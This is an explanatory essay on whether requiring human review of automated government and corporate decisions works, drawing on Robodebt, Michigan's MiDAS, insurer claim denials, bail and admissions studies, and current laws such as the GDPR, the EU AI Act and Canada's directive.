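Software applies the same rule to every case and can handle a thousand more without extra staff. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the UK's data protection regulator, lists faster processing, greater consistency and better fraud detection among the benefits of automated decisions. In 2024, 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, compared with 10 per cent of the large businesses in that group. By November 2025, central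 government's public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools, including some that score welfare claims for risk.

The business figures probably understate how much firms rely on algorithms. The ICO notes that many organisations describe a system as decision support if a person is involved at all. In finance, 55 per cent of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous.

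In 2023, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that the algorithms it runs to detect fraud in Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. This is the largest saving in the assessment, but it is a forecast. Working out the net benefit would also require knowing how many honest claimants the algorithms flag and what it takes to correct those cases.

Requiring human decisions also has disadvantages, including longer waits for applicants. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week and its staff can decide 900. After a year, 5,200 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits almost six weeks before anyone opens her file. If she needs the money for rent, she could lose her home even if the office eventually decides in her favour. The cost of review in the deferral rule should therefore include the applicant's wait as well as the reviewer's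 time.

### An AI interviewer and a human recruiter

An organisation can also automate one stage of a decision and leave the rest to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a test of this at a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same question guide as the recruiters. A recruiter then reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

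*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026, revised version) reports that recruiters made offers to 9.73 per cent of applicants whom an AI interviewed and 8.70 per cent of those whom people interviewed, or about one more offer per hundred applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to still have it a month later. Lower standards don't seem to explain the extra offers, since the paper reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

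The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Transcripts suggest it did better partly because it covered more of the required topics. Given a choice, 78 per cent of applicants picked the AI, perhaps because it could interview them immediately. But 5 per cent of the applicants it interviewed ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the system had technical problems in another 7 per cent of interviews.

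The experiment also shows how automating one stage can move the delay to the next. Among people hired through remote applications, the AI reached the typical applicant in about a third of a day, and recruiters in half a day. Recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide on interviews the AI had conducted and 2.6 days on interviews they had conducted themselves, possibly because they hadn't taken part in the AI's interviews. The whole process took 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, though that difference may be due to chance.

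The AI was also not certain to be cheaper. Jabarian and Henkel estimated that a firm paying Philippine wages and the lowest AI price they considered would need 8,475 interviews to recover an assumed set-up cost of 10,000 dollars. At the highest AI price, each AI interview would cost it more than a human one.

This division of work kept the recruiter accountable for the decision. She had a record of what the applicant said, separate test scores and the authority to decide, and the AI gave her no recommendation to approve. Recruiters also gave the interview less weight, and the language test more, when the AI asked the questions. The results come from one company and one kind of job, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study. The results support letting an AI ask the questions, but they don't show how well it would choose whom to hire.

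### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover welfare overpayments, removed the people who gathered evidence. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income claimants declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. Staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They checked the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for more detailed pay records.

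In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier years. At 20,000 a year, the old method would have taken 43 years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the overview from the official inquiry's report, describes the method that replaced it. The government sent each claimant a letter telling her to explain the mismatch online. If she didn't respond, couldn't explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and recalculated her benefits as if she had earned the average in each one.

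By law, a claimant's benefit depended on her actual earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and then earns $2,000 in each of the next 13. Her annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | While out of work | While working |
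| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income | 0 | 2,000 |
| Benefit she correctly received | 600 | 0 |
| Income according to the average | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | 200 | Not claimed |
| False debt | 400 | 0 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of 13 × 400 = 5,200 dollars. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to 5,720 dollars. The average gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often don't.

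The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

The royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. By January 2017 there were many press reports of false debts, including an account of a young man's suicide. Ministers defended the scheme, and it continued for almost three more years until a Federal Court case established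 that such debts were invalid.

Claimants are still waiting for some of the compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that an earlier settlement paid out about 112 million dollars in 2022, in addition to refunded and cancelled debts. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another 475 million. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered for a share. That is an average of 3,800 dollars each. The law firm handling the claims expects to make fixed payments by March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

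The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion. The original forecast assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant as many debts. But staff had already investigated the most suspicious files from those years and probably found most of the money that people really owed.

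### The Michigan lawsuits

Michigan's MiDAS program, like Robodebt, could act against people simply because they hadn't replied. According to a federal lawsuit by claimants, the program sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud, and the state could then take money from their wages and tax refunds. The state later reversed 93 per cent of the computer-only fraud findings it reviewed.

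The courts took years to establish whom the claimants could sue. In 2019, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal appeals court let claims proceed against agency officials for denying people a fair process. The claimants had also sued contractors involved in the system. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek money from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. That case led to the $20 million settlement, which came more than ten years after the program began and averaged less than $7,000 per claimant before legal fees.

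### Would a person have prevented these failures?

Restoring a human decision-maker alone would not have prevented Robodebt's errors. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on employers' figures to raise a debt if the claimant didn't respond. Staff who follow a faulty rule make the same mistakes as a computer, but more slowly. After September 2016 the automated system sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

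Under Robodebt, claimants no longer had an official who looked for evidence before accusing them. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and issuing debts during the online phase. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

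The department didn't have the staff to investigate, so it made claimants disprove the debt. Some debts went back about five years, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The full system used the average when people didn't respond, but silence isn't evidence of a debt, since someone who has moved house may never receive the letter. By late January 2017, the system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people.

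The debt notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debt, although Murray and colleagues describe the algorithm as comparatively simple. The department could have explained in two sentences that it had divided the claimant's annual income by 26, and many people would have spotted the mistake immediately.

An agency could fix most of these faults without having a person decide every case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated systems work, and publication of their rules so that independent experts can check them. It also recommended that the government consider setting up a body to audit such systems. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures.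 Publishing the rules would have exposed the averaging, but the government had legal advice about it and went ahead anyway.

### Who answers for the result?

Automation can make it harder to establish who was responsible for a mistake. A vendor may have built what the agency ordered, the agency may have trusted the vendor's tests, and the clerk may have followed the procedure. The claimant then has to find out which of them caused the error, even though only they have the records.

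Sometimes most of the blame falls on the person closest to the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' errors, though automation had also left them unprepared to take control when the autopilot disconnected.

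*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) describes how organisations can make people responsible for decisions they don't control. Wagner calls a system quasi-automated if it includes a person only to rubber-stamp its results. For example, software may recommend which airline passengers to search at a border. The officer who carries out the search is formally responsible for it but in practice can't ignore the recommendation. Wagner cites an estimate that EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. If the search is unjustified, the officer may be personally liable, but Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

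To identify quasi-automation, Wagner would look at how much time, training, support and information the person has, and whether the system was designed to serve her or she has to adapt to it. He would also ask whether she can change the result and regularly does so. He treats heavy personal liability as a warning sign, because the organisation may want someone to blame. No single sign is sufficient. Surgeons, for example, have heavy liability but also plenty of control. A reviewer who changes one result in 1,000 may be approving the rest without checking them, but if the software is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, she may be catching every error.

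Some legal safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a token person. Wagner would extend the safeguards to quasi-automated systems and match each person's liability to her control. He points to aviation, where EU rules on reporting incidents call for a culture that doesn't punish staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence. A welfare agency could do the same by holding the head of the programme responsible for a faulty rule, and a caseworker only for what she could have checked.

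### Approval by machine, refusal by a person

An agency could keep much of automation's speed by letting software approve applications but allowing only people to refuse them. Disputes over US health insurance show how this can work and how an insurer can defeat its purpose. Insurers may refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, and many states have long required a doctor to review such refusals.

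A doctor can sign a decision without having judged the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes software that flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or treatments the insurer Cigna would cover for it. Cigna's doctors could then sign off refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Although a refusal may leave the patient with the bill, Cigna responded that the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment.

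In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital, and relied on those estimates to stop paying for care against the advice of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. The plaintiffs claim that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed. This isn't the error rate for all refusals, because few patients appeal and those with strong cases may be more likely to.

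In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The insurance documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling didn't settle whether the algorithm had replaced them, but it means an insurer that promises a human decision may have to show that it provided one.

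Several states have written stricter rules. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves those decisions for physicians and other qualified health professionals. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. An Arizona law, effective from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. Arizona's law comes closest to addressing what Cigna's doctors allegedly did, because it specifies how the doctor must review a refusal as well as who must sign it.

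These laws leave many patients out. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. It also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people at issue in the UnitedHealth case.

Where a physician rule does apply, it changes the insurer's incentives only if the review takes time. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, so the insurer loses money by refusing a $10 claim. A 1.2-second review costs 5 cents, so almost any refusal saves money. A state could monitor these reviews by requiring insurers to report how long doctors spend on refusals and how many of the software's proposals the doctors reject.

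Approval and refusal can also be hard to tell apart. Software that approves ten days of care when the doctor asked for thirty has refused the other twenty, which is why California's ban also covers changes and delays. Some approvals are dangerous too. If software grants a gun licence or prescribes an addictive drug by mistake, the applicant has no reason to appeal.

The rule works worst when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. If an employer has 50 interview slots for 1,000 applicants and lets software fill them all, the software only approves applicants, but the other 950 are turned down without a recruiter having to refuse any of them.

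## Does requiring a human reviewer improve the decision?

Laws that let only doctors refuse treatment are based on the assumption that doctors will stop some of the mistakes software makes. Researchers have tested this assumption on judges, police officers, caseworkers and others. Reviewers often let the software's mistakes through or add their own. But some have caught the software's mistakes, and the circumstances suggest what a reviewer needs in order to catch them.

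### Green's case against required review

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 laws, official guidelines, court cases and manuals. About half restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer. Another 14 stress that a person must have discretion, and seven require the person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them are unlikely to protect people.

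Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the disputed uses, such as bail and child protection, because a person already makes the final decision. Where a decision is fully automated, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token reviewer, as Wagner also warned. Other policies let officials override the algorithm at their discretion, but Green cites experiments and court data in which people tended to reject accurate advice and rely on inaccurate advice.

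Policies that require meaningful human involvement set a higher standard, but people may be unable to meet it. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. In another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Risk scores can also lead people to give risk more weight than other considerations without realising it.

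Green also claims that a human reviewer can make a bad algorithm look safe without being able to fix it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores at sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it can't change a sentence. If it can, the court has to decide whether the score is good enough to use, and telling judges to be careful doesn't settle that.

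The reviewer can also end up taking the blame, as Elish described. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators and said facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. The investigators could have done better work, but they had not chosen the system.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to rule out uses that would be unjust even if the algorithm were accurate, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm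 is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would also need evidence that any planned human review works. It would test the review in a laboratory, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would do the reviews. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

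The proposal sets a stricter standard for algorithms than for people. An agency must show that officials decide better with the algorithm than without it, but it needn't show that the officials' own decisions are good. If nobody runs the study, officials keep deciding without the algorithm, even if they do it poorly. Laboratory tests may also overstate how well reviewers perform, because an official who knows that researchers are watching may read more carefully than she would on her two-hundredth file.

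### What experiments show on average

Unlike Green's review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools its evidence statistically, combining 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combining people and AI tended to reduce performance in tasks that involved making a decision, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

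Combining people with an AI system improved on the people alone when they outperformed the system, but adding a person made the results worse when the system outperformed people. The second situation arises when an agency buys software because it is more accurate than its staff and then has the staff check it. This is probably more common now than when the experiments were run, because the AI systems of 2026 outperform people at more tasks.

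### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead reviewers to confirm a false fraud finding despite evidence against it, or to do nothing because the software raised no alarm. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were, according to research cited by Green.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

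Warning reviewers about the software's mistakes may reduce automation bias but make aversion worse, so an agency needs to know which error its staff make. Kahn and colleagues used a design that can detect both. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice suggests automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite its good advice suggests aversion.

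The cadets were less prone to these distortions, and trusted the algorithm more appropriately, than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. West Point teaches its students about AI, which may have helped. But the academy also selects its students, and only 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey, so the experiment can't establish that training made the difference. The cadets were also answering a twelve-minute questionnaire, with no lives at risk.

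Better software can make review harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a tool was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 300 correct results in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation automates a task because the computer does it better than people, then asks a person to check the computer, which she called an impossible task.

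A tool that is usually right but still makes serious mistakes may therefore be the most dangerous kind to supervise. This is an argument for keeping tools out of high-stakes decisions unless they are significantly better than people. Once a tool is that good, a reviewer who merely agrees with it does less harm. A plainly unreliable tool might still be useful for advice, because people stay alert when they use it. An organisation could also divide the work so that nobody has to watch a machine. At a border, for instance, a gate could match faces to passports while officers decide whose luggage to search.

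Requiring a large margin means giving up smaller improvements. If staff get 8 per cent of cases wrong and a tool gets 7 per cent wrong, a reviewer who approved everything the tool recommended would still leave fewer errors than staff working alone. The margin is worth requiring if the tool is likely to do worse in use than in tests, or if staff will lose the skill they need to take over when it fails. Its size should depend on how likely these problems are and how much harm a failure would do.

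### How a recommendation protects the person who follows it

Officials may also follow an algorithm because they are less likely to get into trouble if they do. Evidence for this comes from Kentucky, where court officers score defendants and describe their cases to a judge by phone. Before June 2011, the officers could tell the judge whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended that judges not require money to release low- and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring did not change, and a judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

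Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these cases. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of this rise could reflect new information. To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the information, Albright compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it. Defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely after it. The recommendation therefore raised the share of these defendants who avoided money bail by at most 6.2 points, from a base of about 16 per cent.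 After allowing for judges who had not previously used the risk levels, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

In most of these cases the judge already knew the risk level, so the recommendation told her nothing new about the defendant. Albright proposes that it changed what a mistake would cost her. In this model, a judge requires money bail if:

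chance of misconduct × blame for a wrong release > chance that money bail leads to jail × cost of jailing

Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and a judge weighs the harm of jailing someone at 20 and the blame for a wrong release at 100. She requires money from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10 per cent. If the blame halves because she can say she followed the law's recommendation, her threshold rises to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent risk now avoids money bail, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

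Albright did not measure blame directly. The judges might also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted, or followed it to avoid having to give a reason. But if they followed it because it shielded them from blame, a reviewer could approve a harmful recommendation for the same reason. A caseworker who confirms a fraud finding can point to the software if the finding turns out to be false, but if she clears someone who did commit fraud, she has only her own judgement to cite.

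Judges did not always follow the recommendation. If they had, every low- and moderate-risk defendant would have been released before trial. Instead, the release rate for these defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). This increase is smaller than the one Albright reports because it counts everyone who left jail, including those who paid bail, while Albright counts defendants whom judges did not ask to pay.

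Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. As a result, a law intended to reduce unnecessary detention protected Black defendants less.

### Reviewers who resisted the score

The best-known evidence that human reviewers don't always rubber-stamp an algorithm's scores comes from Allegheny County's child abuse hotline. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed an incorrect estimate of a family's risk, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers also had the caller's account, which gave them evidence about the family independent of the score.

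*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. It also describes a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, where an algorithm helped advisers decide which students to contact. Roughly two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information the algorithm lacked.

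Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective US university, using 19,545 applications from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models, trained on slightly different past data, that predicted admission about equally well. The models placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers. If officers relied heavily on the scores, they should have admitted applicants more often when shown the higher of the two.

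In an experiment with college admissions officers, the officers' decisions did not depend, on average, on which of two models' scores they saw, even when the models disagreed substantially. This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice between models. But officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result, so the experiment can't show that the scores helped anyone make a better decision. It also can't show whether the officers chose the right applicants, because a college has several aims and no agreed list of people it should admit.

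The officers differed from Kentucky's judges in at least two ways that may explain the result. They had essays and references to read, while a judge had a phone call of a few minutes. They also saw a score from 1 to 10 with no recommended decision, so they couldn't justify their choice by citing an official answer. An agency that wants staff to think for themselves could therefore try showing them the score without a recommendation, though no one has tested that change in the admissions office or compared the two settings directly.

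### What a useful reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, as reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). The person must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and intend to do the job properly. These conditions imply practical requirements for an office that reviews algorithmic decisions, and the experiments give some evidence about which matter most.

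The reviewer needs information that the algorithm didn't use. To check one of MiDAS's fraud findings, for example, she would need a payslip or the claimant's explanation as well as the two wage figures. Allegheny's workers and Georgia State's advisers had such information.

A reviewer also needs enough time. Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the system's known weaknesses. An agency with too few reviewers could do the same, but it would first have to find out where its software is weak. Its reviewers would still miss mistakes in cases that look routine.

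Competence means knowing the subject and how the algorithm tends to fail. Reviewers can lose their knowledge of the subject if they only approve the algorithm's decisions, so an agency could regularly give them cases to decide from scratch. It could also ask them to record a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's. Green cites evidence that this improves how people use an algorithm's advice. However, recording a decision first takes almost as long as having a person decide every case, so it would remove much of the saving from automation.

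A reviewer needs both the authority to override the software and incentives that don't discourage her from using it. If she has to write a page of reasons for each override but can approve with one click, she has a good reason not to override. Requiring a short reason for both choices would treat them more equally. The agency should also judge her by how accurate her decisions are, because a reviewer judged only by how many files she closes can close them fastest by agreeing with the software. Skitka and colleagues found in a 2000 experiment that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

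Finally, the reviewer needs to find out whether she was right. Without feedback, a reviewer who rejects good advice may think her experience is helping her decide well. A judge can't learn what the people she detained would have done if released (the selective labels problem), but a bail court could at least show her what happened to the people she released against the recommendation.

### Testing the review

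Some guidelines suggest that reviewers who almost always agree with the software aren't really reviewing its results. A reviewer's override rate, the share of results they change, is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether the changes were right. In the invented example below, the software gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct results changed to wrong ones | Errors left |
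| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Selective | 50 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Distrusts the software | 200 | 90 | 110 | 120 |

The selective reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, but the selective reviewer removes 40 errors while the random one adds 40. The reviewer who distrusts the software finds nearly all its mistakes but still leaves more errors than there would be with no reviewer. A high target for overrides could encourage reviewers to act this way. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

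An algorithm can influence many decisions even when reviewers often override it. After Kentucky's new law, judges still required money bail from more than half of low- and moderate-risk defendants, despite the recommendation against it, but the recommendation changed many of their other decisions.

An agency can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by seeding errors, or planting wrong results among the real ones and stopping them before they take effect. This can also keep reviewers alert. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a reviewer who distrusts the software could pass easily by overruling most of its results. The agency should therefore also include results it knows are correct and count how many the reviewer changes. It needs many of both, because a reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 44 to 97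 per cent.

Reversal rates, the share of reviewed decisions that an appeal body later changes, come from real cases. An agency can use them to spot a problem, especially if one office or type of case stands out. But they leave out everyone who didn't appeal, so the agency should also reopen a random sample of decisions that no one challenged.

To test how much the software influences the reviewer, a second official can decide the same case without seeing the software's result or the first official's decision. Suppose reviewers who see the software's answer agree with it in 950 of 1,000 cases, while officials who don't see it agree in 820. Seeing the answer then seems to have changed the decision in at least 130 cases. Experienced staff could examine the cases where the two officials disagreed, without knowing which official had seen the answer, to judge whether the software's influence improved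 the decisions. The second official shouldn't treat her work as a backup check, because people may make less effort when they share a monitoring task, as Parasuraman and Manzey warn in a review of automation research.

The tests may show that the agency should stop having a reviewer check the software's decisions. If there are 100 errors without review and 140 with it, the agency could reassign the reviewer to hear people who dispute the facts, where she would have information the software lacks. But if 100 errors are too many, and no reviewer the agency can afford reduces them enough, it should withdraw the software, provided its staff make fewer errors without it.

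## Where do current laws draw the line?

Legislators have to write rules without knowing how well any particular office will review its files, so they restrict decisions by features that a regulator can check from outside: how much the decision affects the person, which field it belongs to, what data the software used, what it inferred and how much of the decision it made. An agency can also test its own reviewers and withdraw software whose mistakes they fail to catch.

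Most laws combine several of these triggers. The table compares eight sets of rules as they stood in December 2026. The GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

| Rules | Decisions covered | Degree of automation | Main requirement | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any with a legal or similarly significant effect | Solely automated | Banned, with three exceptions | In force, no change agreed |
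| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses in eight fields | AI that decides or materially influences the decision | Trained people must be able to oversee the system | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, crime prediction | Whether someone will commit a crime | Any use of AI for the prediction | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Any with a legal or similarly significant effect | No meaningful human involvement | Allowed with safeguards, restricted for sensitive data | In force |
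| California privacy regulations | Finance, housing, education, work, health care | Replaces or substantially replaces a person | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Sole or primary reliance | Sole reliance banned, otherwise a person must corroborate | Effective 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Listed fields, including public benefits | Materially influences the decision | Notice, correction and human review on request | Effective 1 January 2027, enforcement limited |
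| Canada's federal directive | Decisions by federal departments | Assists or replaces a person | A person decides at the two highest impact levels | In force |

### Effect on the person

Article 22 applies in every field, from mortgages to school places, if a decision has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation doesn't define "similarly significant", and the UK, which uses the same threshold, leaves much of the interpretation to its regulator, the ICO. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), refusing a benefit or issuing a fine has a legal effect, and automatically refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one. Recommending a film usually doesn't affect someone that significantly.

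The same decision can be significant for one person and trivial for another. A refused overdraft may annoy one customer and leave another unable to pay her rent. If an organisation can't confidently tell who would be significantly affected, the ICO advises it to give everyone the safeguards.

Canada's federal government grades automated decisions by their effect rather than using a single threshold. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it puts a system into use. One set of questions measures risk, including how vulnerable the people affected are and whether the effects are reversible. The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels: I (up to 25 per cent), II (up to 50), III (up to 75) or IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement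 at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting experts or keeping an audit trail. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points can deduct 15 per cent from the system's risk score. Suppose a system for disability benefits has a risk score of 56 per cent, which puts it at level III, where an official has to make each decision. If the department earns 82 per cent of the mitigation points, the score falls to 56 × 0.85 = 47.6 per cent, and the system drops to level II, where it may make decisions without an official.

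The deduction doesn't change how much the benefit matters to the claimant, but allowing more automation is reasonable if the department's measures make errors rarer or easier to correct. However, the deduction depends on the total score for those measures, so a department could qualify for it through good documentation and consultation while its appeals office remained slow. Departments score themselves, but they have to publish the results, so outsiders can dispute the answers.

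### Domain

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists eight fields in which it classes certain uses of software as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Under essential services, for example, these uses include assessing whether someone qualifies for public benefits or credit, and pricing life and health insurance.

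A system with a listed use is high-risk unless its provider can show that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider can't use this exemption if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their performance, health or behaviour. Most scoring of applicants would therefore remain high-risk even if a recruiter made the decision.

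Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though experiments suggest that awareness alone may not prevent it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

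The EU AI Act's general rules on human oversight do not require a person to decide each case. A bank could perhaps comply by having a trained employee monitor a thousand automated loan decisions, as long as she could step in on any of them. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. No one may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

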